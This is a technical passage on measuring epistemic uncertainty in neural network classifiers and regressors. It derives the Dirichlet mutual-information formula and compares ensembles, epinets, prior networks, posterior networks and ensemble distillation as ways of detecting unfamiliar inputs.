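| Task | Training examples | Resampling part relative to seed part | Ordinary ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation |
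|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News topics | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The part of the estimate due to the random seed was the larger one in every task, and ordinary ensembles reproduced it closely. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they capture most of an estimate that is correct for large training sets.

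The theorem requires that the data identify the weights. If they did, training on a given dataset would always lead to the same solution, and the seed part would be zero. In the experiments the seed part dominates, which suggests that real networks don't meet the conditions under which the bootstrap estimate is known to be correct. Jain and Bates call these conditions doubtful for deep networks and add that the link to the Bayesian quantity is weaker when data are scarce, which is when a user most needs the score to work.

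The result also affects what a high score means. Jain and Bates suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce the uncertainty of predictions more than collecting more data would. If so, part of the disagreement reflects the training procedure, though networks trained from different seeds may still disagree more where the data constrain them less. The experiments don't settle this, because they compare the estimates with each other and not with the amount of data near each input.

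### A cheaper variant: the epinet

Much of the cost of sampling comes from running a large network many times. Osband and colleagues avoid this with the epinet, a small network attached to an ordinary one. It receives features from the large network together with a vector z of random numbers, and its output is added to the class scores:

scores(x, z) = base(x) + learned(x, z) + fixed(x, z)

The base network does not depend on z, so it runs only once per input. The small parts run again for each new z and give a different prediction each time. *Epistemic Neural Networks* calls z the epistemic index, because variation with z is meant to express uncertainty that more data could resolve. With z in place of θ, the sampling formula becomes

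I(y;z) = H(average of π over z) − average of H(π) over z

The fixed part has random weights that training never changes. Before training, it makes the predictions vary with z at every input. Training adjusts the learned part so the predictions fit the training labels for all likely values of z, which cancels much of the variation near the training examples. Far from them, the learned part need not cancel the fixed part, so the variation can remain. Its size there depends on the scale of the fixed part, which the designer must choose, much like a prior.

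Osband and colleagues proved that for a linear model with Gaussian noise, an epinet trained with suitably perturbed labels approaches the exact Bayesian posterior as z gets longer. For deep networks they rely on experiments that evaluate joint predictions, which are the probabilities of combinations of labels. Suppose a network gives a drawing a 50/50 chance of being labelled "rabbit" or "duck", and two people label it. If the drawing is ambiguous, each of the four combinations has a probability of 25%, the predictions do not vary with z, and I(y;z) is zero. If people all use the same label but the training data doesn't show which one, the two labels will match, z determines which one the network predicts, and I(y;z) is 0.693.

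On ImageNet, researchers added an epinet to a trained ResNet and left the ResNet's weights unchanged. The vector z had 30 numbers, and the learned part of the epinet had one hidden layer of 50 units. The fixed part included small random networks that received the image itself, so an unusual image could in principle change the spread of predictions even if its last-layer features looked ordinary. The ResNet and epinet together gave better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 ResNet-50 networks, with fewer parameters than two ResNet-50s. Their accuracy on single images was about the same as the ResNet's alone. According to *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022), the epinets for four sizes of ResNet were several orders of magnitude smaller than the networks they supplemented.

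Good joint predictions on ImageNet show that the variation with z is informative for images like those in the training set, but they do not establish that I(y;z) is high where training images are missing.

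## The closed-form version in evidential models

Evidential models need no sampling, because a formula gives the mutual information I(y;π) directly from the Dirichlet parameters they output. I(y;π) is the information that a label would give about the class probabilities. In these models, it does not equal I(y;θ), the information that a label would give about the weights.

### Weights, class probabilities and label

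Malinin and Gales describe a classifier with three levels. The training data determine a posterior over the weights θ. Given θ and an input x, the network outputs a second-order distribution over the class-probability vectors π. Finally, π gives the probability of each label y. Averaging over the first two levels produces the prediction:

p(y | x, D) = ∫∫ p(y | π) p(π | x, θ) p(θ | D) dπ dθ

Malinin and Gales assign data uncertainty to the factor p(y | π), distributional uncertainty to p(π | x, θ), and model uncertainty to p(θ | D).

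The chain rule of mutual information splits the information from two sources into what the first gives and what the second adds. Applied to θ and then π, it reads

I(y; π, θ) = I(y;θ) + I(y;π|θ)

where the last term is the information that π gives about the label when θ is already known. Taking π first gives

I(y; π, θ) = I(y;π) + I(y;θ|π)

Here the last term is zero, because the label depends on the weights only through π. Equating the two lines gives

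I(y;π) = I(y;θ) + I(y;π|θ)

The two terms on the right are also differences of entropies. Write m(θ) for the mean of the second-order distribution that a network with weights θ outputs. Then

I(y;θ) = H(π̄) − E[H(m(θ))]

I(y;π|θ) = E[H(m(θ))] − E[H(π)]

The first term measures how much the mean predictions differ between networks with different weights. The second measures how widely each network's own distribution spreads around its mean.

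Suppose two evidential networks fit the training data equally well, but at some input one outputs a Dirichlet with parameters (9, 1) and the other outputs one with parameters (1, 9). Their mean predictions are 90/10 and 10/90, so I(y;θ) is 0.368 nats, as in the earlier example with two settings of the weights. The formula derived below gives 0.042 for the spread within each Dirichlet, so the total, I(y;π), is 0.410. Someone who trained only one of the networks would get a score of 0.042 and could not detect the larger term.

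### Which term each model has

In an ordinary Bayesian neural network, each setting of the weights θ gives exactly one vector π, so I(y;π|θ) is zero and only I(y;θ) remains.

An evidential model has the other term. Malinin and Gales replace the posterior over weights with a single trained setting, assuming that this is good enough with suitable regularisation and enough training data. A label can't provide information about a quantity that the model treats as fixed, so I(y;θ) is zero. Jain and Bates make the same point when they call I(y;θ) a fundamentally Bayesian object that requires θ to be random. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, likewise conclude that with fixed weights all of the uncertainty about π is in the Dirichlet, and they call this uncertainty distributional.

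The literature often blurs this difference. In their 2018 paper, Malinin and Gales labelled I(y;θ) "model uncertainty" and I(y;π) "distributional uncertainty". By the chain rule, the second label fits only when the weights are fixed, because otherwise I(y;π) includes the first quantity. In their 2019 follow-up, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, they renamed I(y;π) "knowledge uncertainty", treated this as another name for epistemic uncertainty, and described the evidential network as emulating an ensemble. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, note that researchers use mutual information to quantify epistemic uncertainty in both evidential and Bayesian networks. A single network contains no information about whether many different weights would fit the data, but a reader could easily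 conclude that a high evidential score means they would.

If we treat the Dirichlet as a belief about π and update it by adding one count for the observed class, the score I(y;π) is the information about π that we expect to gain from one label. This update is hypothetical, because training on the new label would change the network's weights, which might move the Dirichlet at x by more or less than one count.

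Ulmer and colleagues mention methods that restore the missing term by combining a Dirichlet output with a distribution over the weights. These methods give both terms, but they take more computation. *Regression Prior Networks* (Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues, 2020) describes another approach, which trains an evidential network to reproduce the spread of an existing ensemble's predictions. If the network does so accurately, its evidential score approximates the ensemble's I(y;θ), even though its own weights are fixed.

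### Deriving the Dirichlet formula

For one evidential network, the score is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy under the Dirichlet. The first part is simple, because the mean probability of class k is α_k/α0:

H(π̄) = −Σ (α_k/α0) ln(α_k/α0)

The average entropy is −Σ E[π_k ln π_k], and it takes three steps.

1. Remove the factor π_k. As in the counting rule, multiplying the Dirichlet density by π_k gives the Dirichlet with α_k + 1 in place of α_k, here multiplied by the constant α_k/α0. Therefore E[π_k ln π_k] equals α_k/α0 times the average of ln π_k under this updated Dirichlet.

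2. Find the average of ln π_k under any Dirichlet. The density contains a normalising constant B(α), the integral of π_1^(α_1 − 1) × … × π_K^(α_K − 1) over the simplex. Differentiating that product with respect to α_k multiplies it by ln π_k, so the derivative of ln B(α) is exactly the average of ln π_k. The constant has a standard form, ln B(α) = Σ ln Γ(α_j) − ln Γ(α0), where the gamma function Γ extends the factorial to all positive numbers. The digamma function ψ is the derivative of ln Γ, and so E[ln π_k] = ψ(α_k) − ψ(α0).

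3. Apply this to the updated Dirichlet, in which both α_k and the total are larger by one:

E[π_k ln π_k] = (α_k/α0) [ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α0 + 1)]

Subtracting the average entropy from H(π̄) gives the formula that Malinin and Gales published:

I(y;π) = −Σ (α_k/α0) [ln(α_k/α0) − ψ(α_k + 1) + ψ(α0 + 1)]

The digamma function is less exotic than it looks. For a whole number n,

ψ(n + 1) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n − 0.577…

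The constant cancels because the formula contains only differences of ψ. With whole-number parameters, ψ(α0 + 1) − ψ(α_k + 1) equals 1/(α_k + 1) + … + 1/α0, the same sum that gave the average entropy in the two-class counting example.

In each term of the formula, α_k/α0 is the probability of a label of class k, and the bracket, with its sign reversed, is the information that this label would give about π.

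### Three cases with three classes

The table applies the formula to three Dirichlets. The entropies and the mutual information are in nats.

| Parameters | Mean prediction | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 20, 20) | 33/33/33 | 1.099 | 1.082 | 0.016 |
| (58, 1, 1) | 97/2/2 | 0.169 | 0.155 | 0.014 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 33/33/33 | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 |

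For a Dirichlet with parameters (20, 20, 20), the total entropy is ln 3, or 1.0986, and the average entropy is 1/21 + 1/22 + … + 1/60, or 1.0821. The mutual information is the difference, 0.0165. The flat Dirichlet has the same total entropy, but its average entropy is only 1/2 + 1/3, so its mutual information is 0.265.

The first and last rows have the same mean prediction, but their mutual information differs by a factor of 16.

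The first two rows are the reverse case. One prediction is uniform and the other gives one class a probability of 97%, yet their mutual information is nearly the same. At (20, 20, 20), each of the three labels would give 0.0165 nats. At (58, 1, 1), a label of the first class would give only 0.0003, because that label is already likely. A label of either other class would give 0.414, and although the two together have only a 1 in 30 chance of occurring, they account for 98% of the mutual information.

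A score that treats these two inputs alike is little help to a user who wants to know whether a prediction is likely to be wrong. It is suitable for finding where training data is missing, provided that the network's parameters reflect 60 examples' worth of evidence at both inputs.

The flat Dirichlet's mutual information, 0.265, is well below the upper bound of ln 3 (about 1.10). Dirichlets with parameters below 1 can score higher, so the flat Dirichlet is not the most uncertain one by this measure.

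### The score depends almost entirely on α0

Liu and colleagues proved that when the Dirichlet is concentrated,

I(y;π) ≈ (K − 1)/(2α0)

The proof replaces ψ(x + 1) with ln x + 1/(2x), which is accurate for large x. The logarithms then cancel, and the term for class k becomes (α_k/α0) × [1/(2α_k) − 1/(2α0)]. When this is multiplied out, the first part is 1/(2α0) for every class, however probable the class is, so the K classes contribute K/(2α0). The second parts add up to 1/(2α0), and subtracting them gives a total of (K − 1)/(2α0).

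The variance also shows why the mean prediction drops out. Under a Dirichlet, π_k has variance π̄_k(1 − π̄_k)/(α0 + 1), where π̄_k is its mean. Summed over the classes, the variance is 0.0109 for (20, 20, 20) and 0.0011 for (58, 1, 1), a tenfold difference. But mutual information is an average KL divergence, which for small deviations is close to the sum of (π_k − π̄_k)²/(2π̄_k). Averaging this divides each variance by 2π̄_k, so the π̄_k cancels and the sum over classes is (K − 1)/(2(α0 + 1)), which for large α0 is the same result. The two-class expression that Jain and Bates credit to MacKay contains the same division.

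With three classes, the approximation is 1/α0. For (20, 20, 20) it gives 0.0167, while the exact value is 0.0165. For the flat Dirichlet it gives 0.333, which is 26% too high, but α0 is only 3 there, too small to expect accuracy.

For (58, 1, 1) the approximation also gives 0.0167, and the exact value is 0.0141. This 18% error doesn't go away as α0 grows. For (998, 1, 1) the approximation gives 0.00100 and the exact value is 0.00085. The proof expands ψ separately for each class, so it is valid only when every α_k is large, and here two of them stay at 1. Confident predictions often have this form, because many evidential networks start each parameter at 1 and add evidence mainly to the predicted class.

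The size of the error matters for ranking, and an exact rearrangement of the formula puts a limit on it:

α0 × I(y;π) = Σ g(α_k) − g(α0), where g(a) = a [ψ(a + 1) − ln a]

The function g rises slowly from 0.42 at a = 1 towards 0.5, so for three classes with every α_k at least 1, the right-hand side lies between 0.80 and 1. If α0 is more than 26% larger at one input than at another, the first input must have lower mutual information, whatever the mean predictions are. With ten classes, a difference of 21% is enough.

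### Comparison with vacuity

Many evidential models use a simpler score called vacuity. They set α_k = e_k + 1, where e_k is a non-negative output treated as evidence for class k, and assign each class a belief of e_k/α0. The beliefs add up to less than one, and the remainder, K/α0, is the vacuity. At (58, 1, 1), the first class has a belief of 0.95 and the vacuity is 0.05. At (20, 20, 20), each class has a belief of 0.317 and the vacuity is again 0.05. The flat Dirichlet has no evidence and a vacuity of 1.

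Vacuity depends only on α0, and mutual information depends almost entirely on it, so the two rank inputs in almost the same order. They can disagree when two inputs have similar values of α0. A Dirichlet with parameters (53, 1, 1) has a slightly higher vacuity than one with parameters (20, 20, 20), 0.055 against 0.050, but a slightly lower mutual information, 0.0154 against 0.0165. The limits above do not hold for parameters below 1, where g falls towards zero and the two scores can diverge much further.

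In experiments, the choice between vacuity and mutual information can make very little difference. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with four evidential methods and tested whether several scores could detect unfamiliar images. With the original evidential method and photographs of house numbers, vacuity had an AUROC of 84.98% and mutual information 84.97%. Their AUROCs differed by at most 0.04 percentage points across all four methods and all three sets of unfamiliar images, which were house numbers, traffic signs and CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 other classes). The highest class probability in the mean prediction, which does not depend on α0 in the same way, differed from vacuity by up to 2.5 points.

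The algebra and the equal AUROCs suggest that replacing one score with the other in such networks would bring little improvement, although equal AUROCs don't prove that the rankings are identical. Jürgens and colleagues list 16 evidential methods, of which four use mutual information and six use the total concentration itself, under the name pseudo-counts. For ranking inputs, the choice between these two scores matters less than their names suggest, and far less than how the network learns α0.

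### Woo's formula for Bayesian networks

The Dirichlet formula can also be applied to networks that have a distribution over weights. In *Analytic Mutual Information in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Woo (2022) assumes that the predictions of a network with MC dropout follow a Dirichlet distribution, and estimates the Dirichlet's parameters from sampled predictions by an iterative maximum-likelihood method. The mutual information is then calculated with a closed formula instead of the usual difference between sampled entropies.

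Woo's formula is much longer than the one above and contains ratios of normalising constants, B(α with α_k + 1)/B(α). Each ratio equals α_k/α0, and after this substitution most of the terms cancel, leaving exactly the formula of Malinin and Gales. The interpretation is different because Woo's Dirichlet summarises disagreement between sampled weights, so the result is an estimate of I(y;θ).

Woo tested the formula in active learning, adding 30 images per round on MNIST and 50 on EMNIST, a similar dataset of handwritten characters. On average over three repetitions, the formula did about as well as the usual sampling estimate on MNIST and as well or better on EMNIST. Neither version did much better than choosing images at random, which Woo attributes to redundancy among the selected images.

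The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the distribution of predictions matches a Dirichlet. If half of the sampled networks predict 90/10 and the other half 10/90, the Dirichlet with the same mean and variance has both parameters equal to 0.28. The formula then gives 0.41, while the actual mutual information is 0.368.

### Predicting numbers instead of classes

In regression, where y is a number, a Gaussian distribution replaces the vector π. The evidential network outputs a distribution over the Gaussian's mean μ and variance σ². Jürgens and colleagues describe the usual choice, the normal-inverse-gamma distribution. It has four parameters: a best guess for μ, a strength ν for that guess, and two that describe σ². The strength ν plays a similar role to α0.

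The mutual information between y and the pair (μ, σ²) is again the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual Gaussians. The averaged prediction is a Student's t distribution, which resembles a Gaussian but gives more probability to extreme values. Malinin and colleagues derived the mutual information in closed form for networks that predict several numbers at once.

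The formula is simplest when the noise variance σ² is already known. The network's uncertainty about μ then has variance σ²/ν, so the averaged prediction has variance σ²(1 + 1/ν). The entropy of a Gaussian grows with half the logarithm of its variance, and σ² cancels in the difference:

I(y;μ) = ½ ln(1 + 1/ν)

This is 0.347 for ν = 1 and 0.048 for ν = 10. For large ν it is close to 1/(2ν), which matches the Dirichlet approximation for two classes with ν in place of α0.

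Papers on regression more often use the variance of μ as the score, here σ²/ν. Unlike the mutual information, this variance doubles when the noise variance doubles while the evidence ν stays the same. It also depends on the unit of measurement. Changing from metres to centimetres multiplies it by 10,000 and leaves the mutual information unchanged. Malinin and colleagues raise this problem for networks that estimate depth from photographs, where the range of distances varies widely between images.

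For an ensemble of regression networks, the mutual information has no tractable formula, because the average of different Gaussians is not a Gaussian. To compare ensembles with evidential networks, Malinin and colleagues suggest using the average KL divergence between pairs of predictions, which is never smaller than the mutual information.

The formula gives a high score whenever ν is low, but the network still has to learn to lower ν where data are missing. *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021) reports an experiment with 100 networks trained on the same kind of synthetic data. Overall, ν dropped where the data became sparse, but some networks did not learn this pattern. The pattern also depended strongly on the size of the training set. With fewer examples the networks overfitted, and with more examples ν was high everywhere.

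## How training makes the score rise away from the data

An evidential model's mutual information depends almost entirely on its total concentration α0. The score can indicate a lack of training data only if the network outputs a large α0 where training examples are plentiful and a small α0 where they are sparse, but ordinary training does not produce this pattern.

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability the network gives to the correct label. This probability depends only on the ratios of the α_k, so the loss doesn't determine α0. The table shows three Dirichlets that all predict 90/10 at an input whose correct label is the first class.

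| Parameters | α0 | Cross-entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | 0.105 | 0.180 |
| (9, 1) | 10 | 0.105 | 0.042 |
| (90, 10) | 100 | 0.105 | 0.005 |

With α_k = exp(z_k), cross-entropy pulls the scores z_k of the correct and incorrect classes apart but does not shift them all up or down together. If two scores both start at 0 and training moves them equally far apart until the prediction is 90/10, the parameters end up at 3 and 1/3. If both start at 3, the parameters end up at 60 and 6.7. The value of α0 then depends on the initial weights, not on the number of examples.

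### Flat targets for unfamiliar inputs

Malinin and Gales call their evidential models prior networks. They train them on two sets of inputs at once, the labelled training set and a set of OOD inputs. The target for a labelled input is a sharp Dirichlet near the corner of its class, and the target for an OOD input is the flat Dirichlet. The 2018 loss is

L = average over training inputs of KL(sharp target ‖ Dir(α(x))) + average over OOD inputs of KL(flat Dirichlet ‖ Dir(α(x)))

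Here the KL divergence compares two densities over π, so an integral replaces the sum over classes.

The designer chooses how sharp the target is. Malinin and Gales used a total concentration of 1,000 for handwritten digits and house numbers, and 100 for CIFAR-10. They also gave the wrong classes a little probability in the target's mean, because a Dirichlet with all its weight on one class would be an infinitely narrow spike. For the digits, they generated OOD images from a statistical model of the training images, with the model's variation exaggerated. For CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100 photographs.

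Every training image has the same target concentration, regardless of how many similar images are in the training set. For an input in a sparse region, α0 depends on whether any of the OOD examples are nearby. If none are, the network has to extrapolate.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The 2018 loss also goes wrong where classes overlap. Suppose two classes are equally common at some input, and the target parameters are (101, 1) for a label of the first class and (1, 101) for a label of the second. Training on both labels is equivalent to training on an equal mixture of the two targets. This mixture has one peak near 100/0, another near 0/100, and almost no density around 50/50, where the target should have a single sharp peak.

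The forward KL divergence, KL(target ‖ model), becomes very large if the model has almost no density where the target has a lot, so the model has to cover both peaks. The Dirichlet that does this best has both parameters equal to about 0.21, so its density is lowest in the middle and rises towards both ends. Its α0 is 0.42, even less than the flat Dirichlet's 2.

*Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* swaps the order to KL(model ‖ target). Averaging this loss over the labels averages the logarithms of the target densities instead of the densities. For Dirichlets, this means averaging their parameters. The combined target in the example is therefore a single Dirichlet with parameters (51, 51), which has a sharp peak at 50/50.

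The table compares the results with the flat target for OOD inputs. It includes the differential entropy of the density over π. For two classes, this is 0 for the flat Dirichlet and negative for any more concentrated density, including one concentrated at both ends.

| Input and loss | Parameters | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD input | (1, 1) | 0.193 | 0 |
| Class overlap, forward KL | (0.21, 0.21) | 0.457 | −1.9 |
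| Class overlap, reverse KL | (51, 51) | 0.005 | −1.6 |

Training with forward KL gives a well-sampled but ambiguous input more than twice the mutual information of an out-of-distribution input, while training with reverse KL gives the ambiguous input a score close to zero, as it should.

Training with forward KL can also make predictions less accurate. Prior networks trained with forward KL and no additional cross-entropy loss misclassified 14.7% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 7.5% for those trained with reverse KL and 8.0% for ordinary networks.

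Reverse KL also gives a simple formula for α0 where training and OOD inputs mix. Let β be the extra concentration that the designer assigns to the correct class (100 in the example), and γ the weight of the OOD part of the loss. A network flexible enough to reach the minimum at every input would output

α0 = K + β × p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + γ p_out(x))

where p_in and p_out are the densities of training and OOD inputs at x. With two classes and γ = 1, α0 is 92 where training inputs are nine times as dense as OOD inputs, and 52 where the two are equally dense. Doubling the size of both datasets changes neither value. Where there are no OOD inputs, α0 is 102 whether the region contains ten training examples or ten thousand. Where there are no inputs of either kind, the loss does not constrain it at all.

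Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, object that no list of OOD examples can represent everything that differs from the training data. They trained two prior networks on handwritten digits, one with random noise as OOD data and the other with pictures of clothing. The second network detected clothing perfectly but was much less reliable on Japanese characters.

### Three Gaussian classes

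Both papers on prior networks use an artificial problem in which the right answer is visible. Three classes form round Gaussian clusters in a plane, with their centres equally far apart. In the 2018 paper, Malinin and Gales trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, first on narrow clusters that did not overlap and then on clusters four times as wide.

With narrow clusters, the entropy of the mean prediction and the differential entropy were both low near the data and high elsewhere, so either could have served as a warning. With wide clusters, the entropy of the mean prediction was high both where the classes overlapped and far from the data, so it could not distinguish these regions. The differential entropy was low throughout the training data and high only outside it.

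This result holds for differential entropy but not for mutual information. The Dirichlet that forward KL favours in an overlap has a low differential entropy, because its density is concentrated at the ends, but a high mutual information. The 2019 paper on reverse KL repeated the experiment with the wide clusters and mapped both scores. After training with forward KL, mutual information was higher along the boundaries between classes than outside the data. After training with reverse KL, it was low throughout the data and high outside. Malinin and Gales had seen a similar reversal in 2018. When they added strong noise to handwritten digits, the AUROC for detecting other characters fell to 22% with mutual information but stayed near 100% with differential entropy.

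The experiment supports the change of loss, but it is an easy test of whether the score rises away from the data. In the 2019 version, the OOD training points formed a thin shell around the clusters. Such a shell can completely enclose data in a plane, giving the network OOD examples in every direction, but it can't enclose a collection of photographs.

### Penalising evidence for the wrong classes

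Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, do without OOD data. Their network outputs the same evidence values e_k that define vacuity, with α_k = e_k + 1. Let y_k be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The main part of the loss is the expected squared difference between y and π, which splits into an error and a variance:

Σ (y_k − π̄_k)² + Σ π̄_k(1 − π̄_k)/(α0 + 1)

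Sensoy and colleagues also tried two losses based on cross-entropy, but found that these produced too much evidence and were less stable.

The loss also includes a penalty, λ × KL(Dir(α̃) ‖ flat Dirichlet), where α̃ is α with the correct class's parameter replaced by 1, so that only evidence for wrong classes is penalized. For parameters (58, 1, 1), the divergence is zero if the first class is correct and 5.5 if the second is. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data so that the network does not settle too early on giving no evidence.

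At an input where every example has the same label, more evidence for that class always lowers the loss. With two classes, the loss is 0.026 for ten units of evidence and 0.0004 for a hundred. The loss has no minimum at any finite α0, however many examples there are, so the final α0 depends on how long training lasts and how freely the network can raise its outputs.

Where two classes overlap evenly, the loss counts evidence for either class as wrong whenever an example has the other label. When λ, a constant in the loss, is 1, the loss is lowest with both Dirichlet parameters at about 1.12. The mutual information is then 0.177, close to the flat Dirichlet's 0.193, so the overlap looks like a region with missing data even if it has unlimited examples. With λ = 0.01, both parameters would be about 25 and the mutual information would be 0.010.

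Sensoy and colleagues partly intend this, since they prefer the total evidence to shrink to zero when the network cannot classify an example correctly. That is reasonable for a warning about likely errors, but not for a score meant to distinguish overlapping classes from scarce data. However, a trained network may not reach the optimum. In Ulmer and colleagues' Iris example, where two species overlapped, this type of network placed its density between them instead of spreading it over the whole triangle.

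The loss contains no term for inputs away from the training data. Sensoy and colleagues explain that a network learns to treat certain patterns as evidence. For example, a large circle may count as evidence for the digit zero. Training on sixes, which also contain a circle, should make it count for less. An unfamiliar image might produce little evidence because it contains few of the learned patterns.

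It is plausible but not guaranteed that training makes mutual information rise away from the data. Far from the data, the outputs of a ReLU network change at a constant rate. If the evidence for even one class is rising there, α0 grows without limit and the mutual information falls to zero.

The original experiments do not resolve this question. Sensoy and colleagues tested their network on letters after training it on digits, and on photographs from classes left out of training. To compare it fairly with other methods, they measured the entropy of the mean prediction, which can be high either because training data is scarce or because classes overlap.

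### Pseudo-counts from an estimated density

Posterior networks try to restore the link between Dirichlet parameters and counts. Charpentier and colleagues compute the parameters in three steps:

1. An encoder, which is an ordinary neural network, turns the input x into a short vector z.
2. For each class c, a normalising flow estimates the density p(z | c) of that class's training examples. A normalising flow is a network that reshapes a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, through reversible steps. The resulting density always integrates to one.
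3. The parameter for class c is α_c = 1 + N_c × p(z | c), where N_c is the number of training examples in the class.

The second term in step 3 is a pseudo-count. The pseudo-counts for class c integrate to a fixed total, N_c, over all possible vectors z, so raising the density near the training examples lowers it elsewhere. An input whose vector falls where the density is near zero gets an almost flat Dirichlet, even though the network was not trained on any OOD examples.

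The encoder and the flows train together on the loss

average over training examples of [ψ(α0) − ψ(α_y)] − λ × differential entropy

where α_y is the parameter of the correct class and the differential entropy is also an average over the training examples. The first part is the expected cross-entropy under the Dirichlet, and the second favours spread-out Dirichlets. Charpentier and colleagues set λ to 0.00001. If the network could choose its parameters freely at each input, this loss would lead to a total concentration of K + 1/λ, or slightly over 100,000, regardless of the amount of data. Any connection with counts has to come from the flows and their budget.

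Their tests support this. On a plane with three Gaussian clusters, the complete network was certain only around the cluster centres. Versions without the flows, or with ordinary cross-entropy instead of the loss above, did not show this pattern.

A pseudo-count depends on the scale and dimension of z as well as on the number of similar examples. Suppose a class has 1,000 examples, and z has one coordinate, spread evenly over an interval of length 10. The density is 0.1, so the pseudo-count is 100, and doubling the data doubles it. If the encoder squeezes the same examples into an interval of length 1, the pseudo-count becomes 1,000. If z instead has six coordinates and the examples evenly fill a cube with sides of length 10, the pseudo-count is 0.001, and the Dirichlet is nearly flat even in the middle of the data.

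The number of coordinates therefore matters, and Charpentier and colleagues found that too many made the network perform worse. They also followed the encoder with batch normalisation, which rescales each coordinate to a standard average and spread. When they trained the flows on top of an already trained encoder, accuracy on a set of sensor readings was 98% with this step and 15% without it. Batch normalisation fixes the overall scale, but the encoder can still compress each class into a tight cluster and so raise that class's pseudo-counts.

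A successor model, *Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021), uses one density for all the classes. It takes the class proportions from a separate softmax output and multiplies them by a single pseudo-count. It also replaces the number of training examples with a budget that scales with the number of coordinates. This helps the density cover a larger space but weakens the link to dataset size.

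They proved that, for encoders made of ReLUs, the pseudo-count goes to zero as one moves far from the data by multiplying almost any input by an ever larger number. The theorem requires that no coordinate of z be a linear combination of the others in any of the encoder's linear regions, and that the density have bounded derivatives. As the input grows, z goes to infinity and the density there vanishes, so the Dirichlet becomes flat, whereas in Ulmer and Cinà's theorem the mutual information of sampled networks settles at a value that may be high or low.

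The theorem concerns extreme distances, not gaps between clusters or inputs with unusual content. The budget also applies to the vectors z, not the inputs, so any number of unfamiliar inputs can share a vector with familiar ones. Charpentier and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects by shape. If z contains no information about colour, the network will probably not detect a change of colour. In the experiment by Li and colleagues in which dogs' features overlapped with cats', a density fitted to those features would have given the dogs high pseudo-counts.

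### Copying the spread of an ensemble

Distillation takes the target from an existing ensemble. Ordinary distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the ensemble's average prediction, which discards the disagreement. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, run each of the M networks on every training input and store all M predictions. They then train an evidential student to output a Dirichlet under which these predictions are likely. Its loss at an input x is

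−(1/M) × [ln Dir(π(θ_1) | α(x)) + … + ln Dir(π(θ_M) | α(x))]

The spread of the ensemble's predictions now determines α0, so the designer does not have to choose a target concentration. For two classes, predictions spread as widely as the beliefs about the unknown coin give parameters of about (1, 1), and predictions as close together as the beliefs after the 98 tosses give about (50, 50). The student's score can only be as informative as the ensemble's, so it is also low for inputs far from the data on which all the networks agree.

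A further problem is that Malinin and colleagues train the student on the original training inputs, where the ensemble members were all trained on the correct labels and mostly agree. The student gets no direct information about their disagreement on other inputs. In the experiments for *Natural Posterior Network*, ensembles usually recognised CIFAR-10-style images with pixel values far outside the normal range as unfamiliar, but distilled students did not.

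The method doesn't require this choice. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) gives the same loss for a general set of inputs. Because the ensemble supplies the targets, unlabelled inputs from regions with little training data would work, if someone can collect them.

The student is also difficult to train because the ensemble's predictions on training inputs often lie close to a corner of the simplex, while the untrained student's density lies mostly near the centre, so the two barely overlap. Malinin and colleagues therefore move both towards the centre by dividing the class scores of the ensemble and the student by a number greater than one, called the temperature. They lower the temperature to one as training proceeds.

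The logarithms in the loss cause more trouble when there are many classes. In *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021) consider a student that starts with a flat Dirichlet and an ensemble that gives one class a probability of 99.99% and divides the rest equally. They compare gradients, which measure how strongly the loss responds to each class score. With 1,000 classes and ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient is about 1 for the likely class and 0.001 for each unlikely class. With the Dirichlet loss, it is about 7.5 for the likely class and 8.6 for each unlikely class. Since there are 999 unlikely classes, the student mostly learns how the ensemble distributes tiny probabilities among them. They could not get this loss to start converging on ImageNet or on a translation task with 40,000 classes.

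They solve this by first summarising the ensemble's predictions as a single Dirichlet, the proxy, and then training the student towards it with reverse KL. The proxy's parameters are

β_k = β0 π̄_k + 1, with β0 = (K − 1)/(2D)

where D is the average of KL(π̄ ‖ π(θ_m)) over the ensemble. This is the same as the ensemble's mutual information except that the two arguments of the divergence have changed places, which makes little difference when the predictions are close together. The formula reverses the approximation I(y;π) ≈ (K − 1)/(2α0) from the previous section. A student that matches the proxy therefore has nearly the same mutual information as the ensemble, as long as the disagreement is small and β0 is much larger than K.

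When the networks disagree more, the 1 added to each parameter limits the score. Two networks that predict 90/10 and 10/90 have a mutual information of 0.368, but their proxy has parameters (1.49, 1.49) and a mutual information of 0.141. With two classes, the proxy's score cannot exceed the flat Dirichlet's 0.193. Ryabinin and colleagues found that adding 1 made training more stable. They mainly want the student to rank inputs in a similar order to the ensemble, which it can do even if its scores span a smaller range.

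## What the score treats as most uncertain

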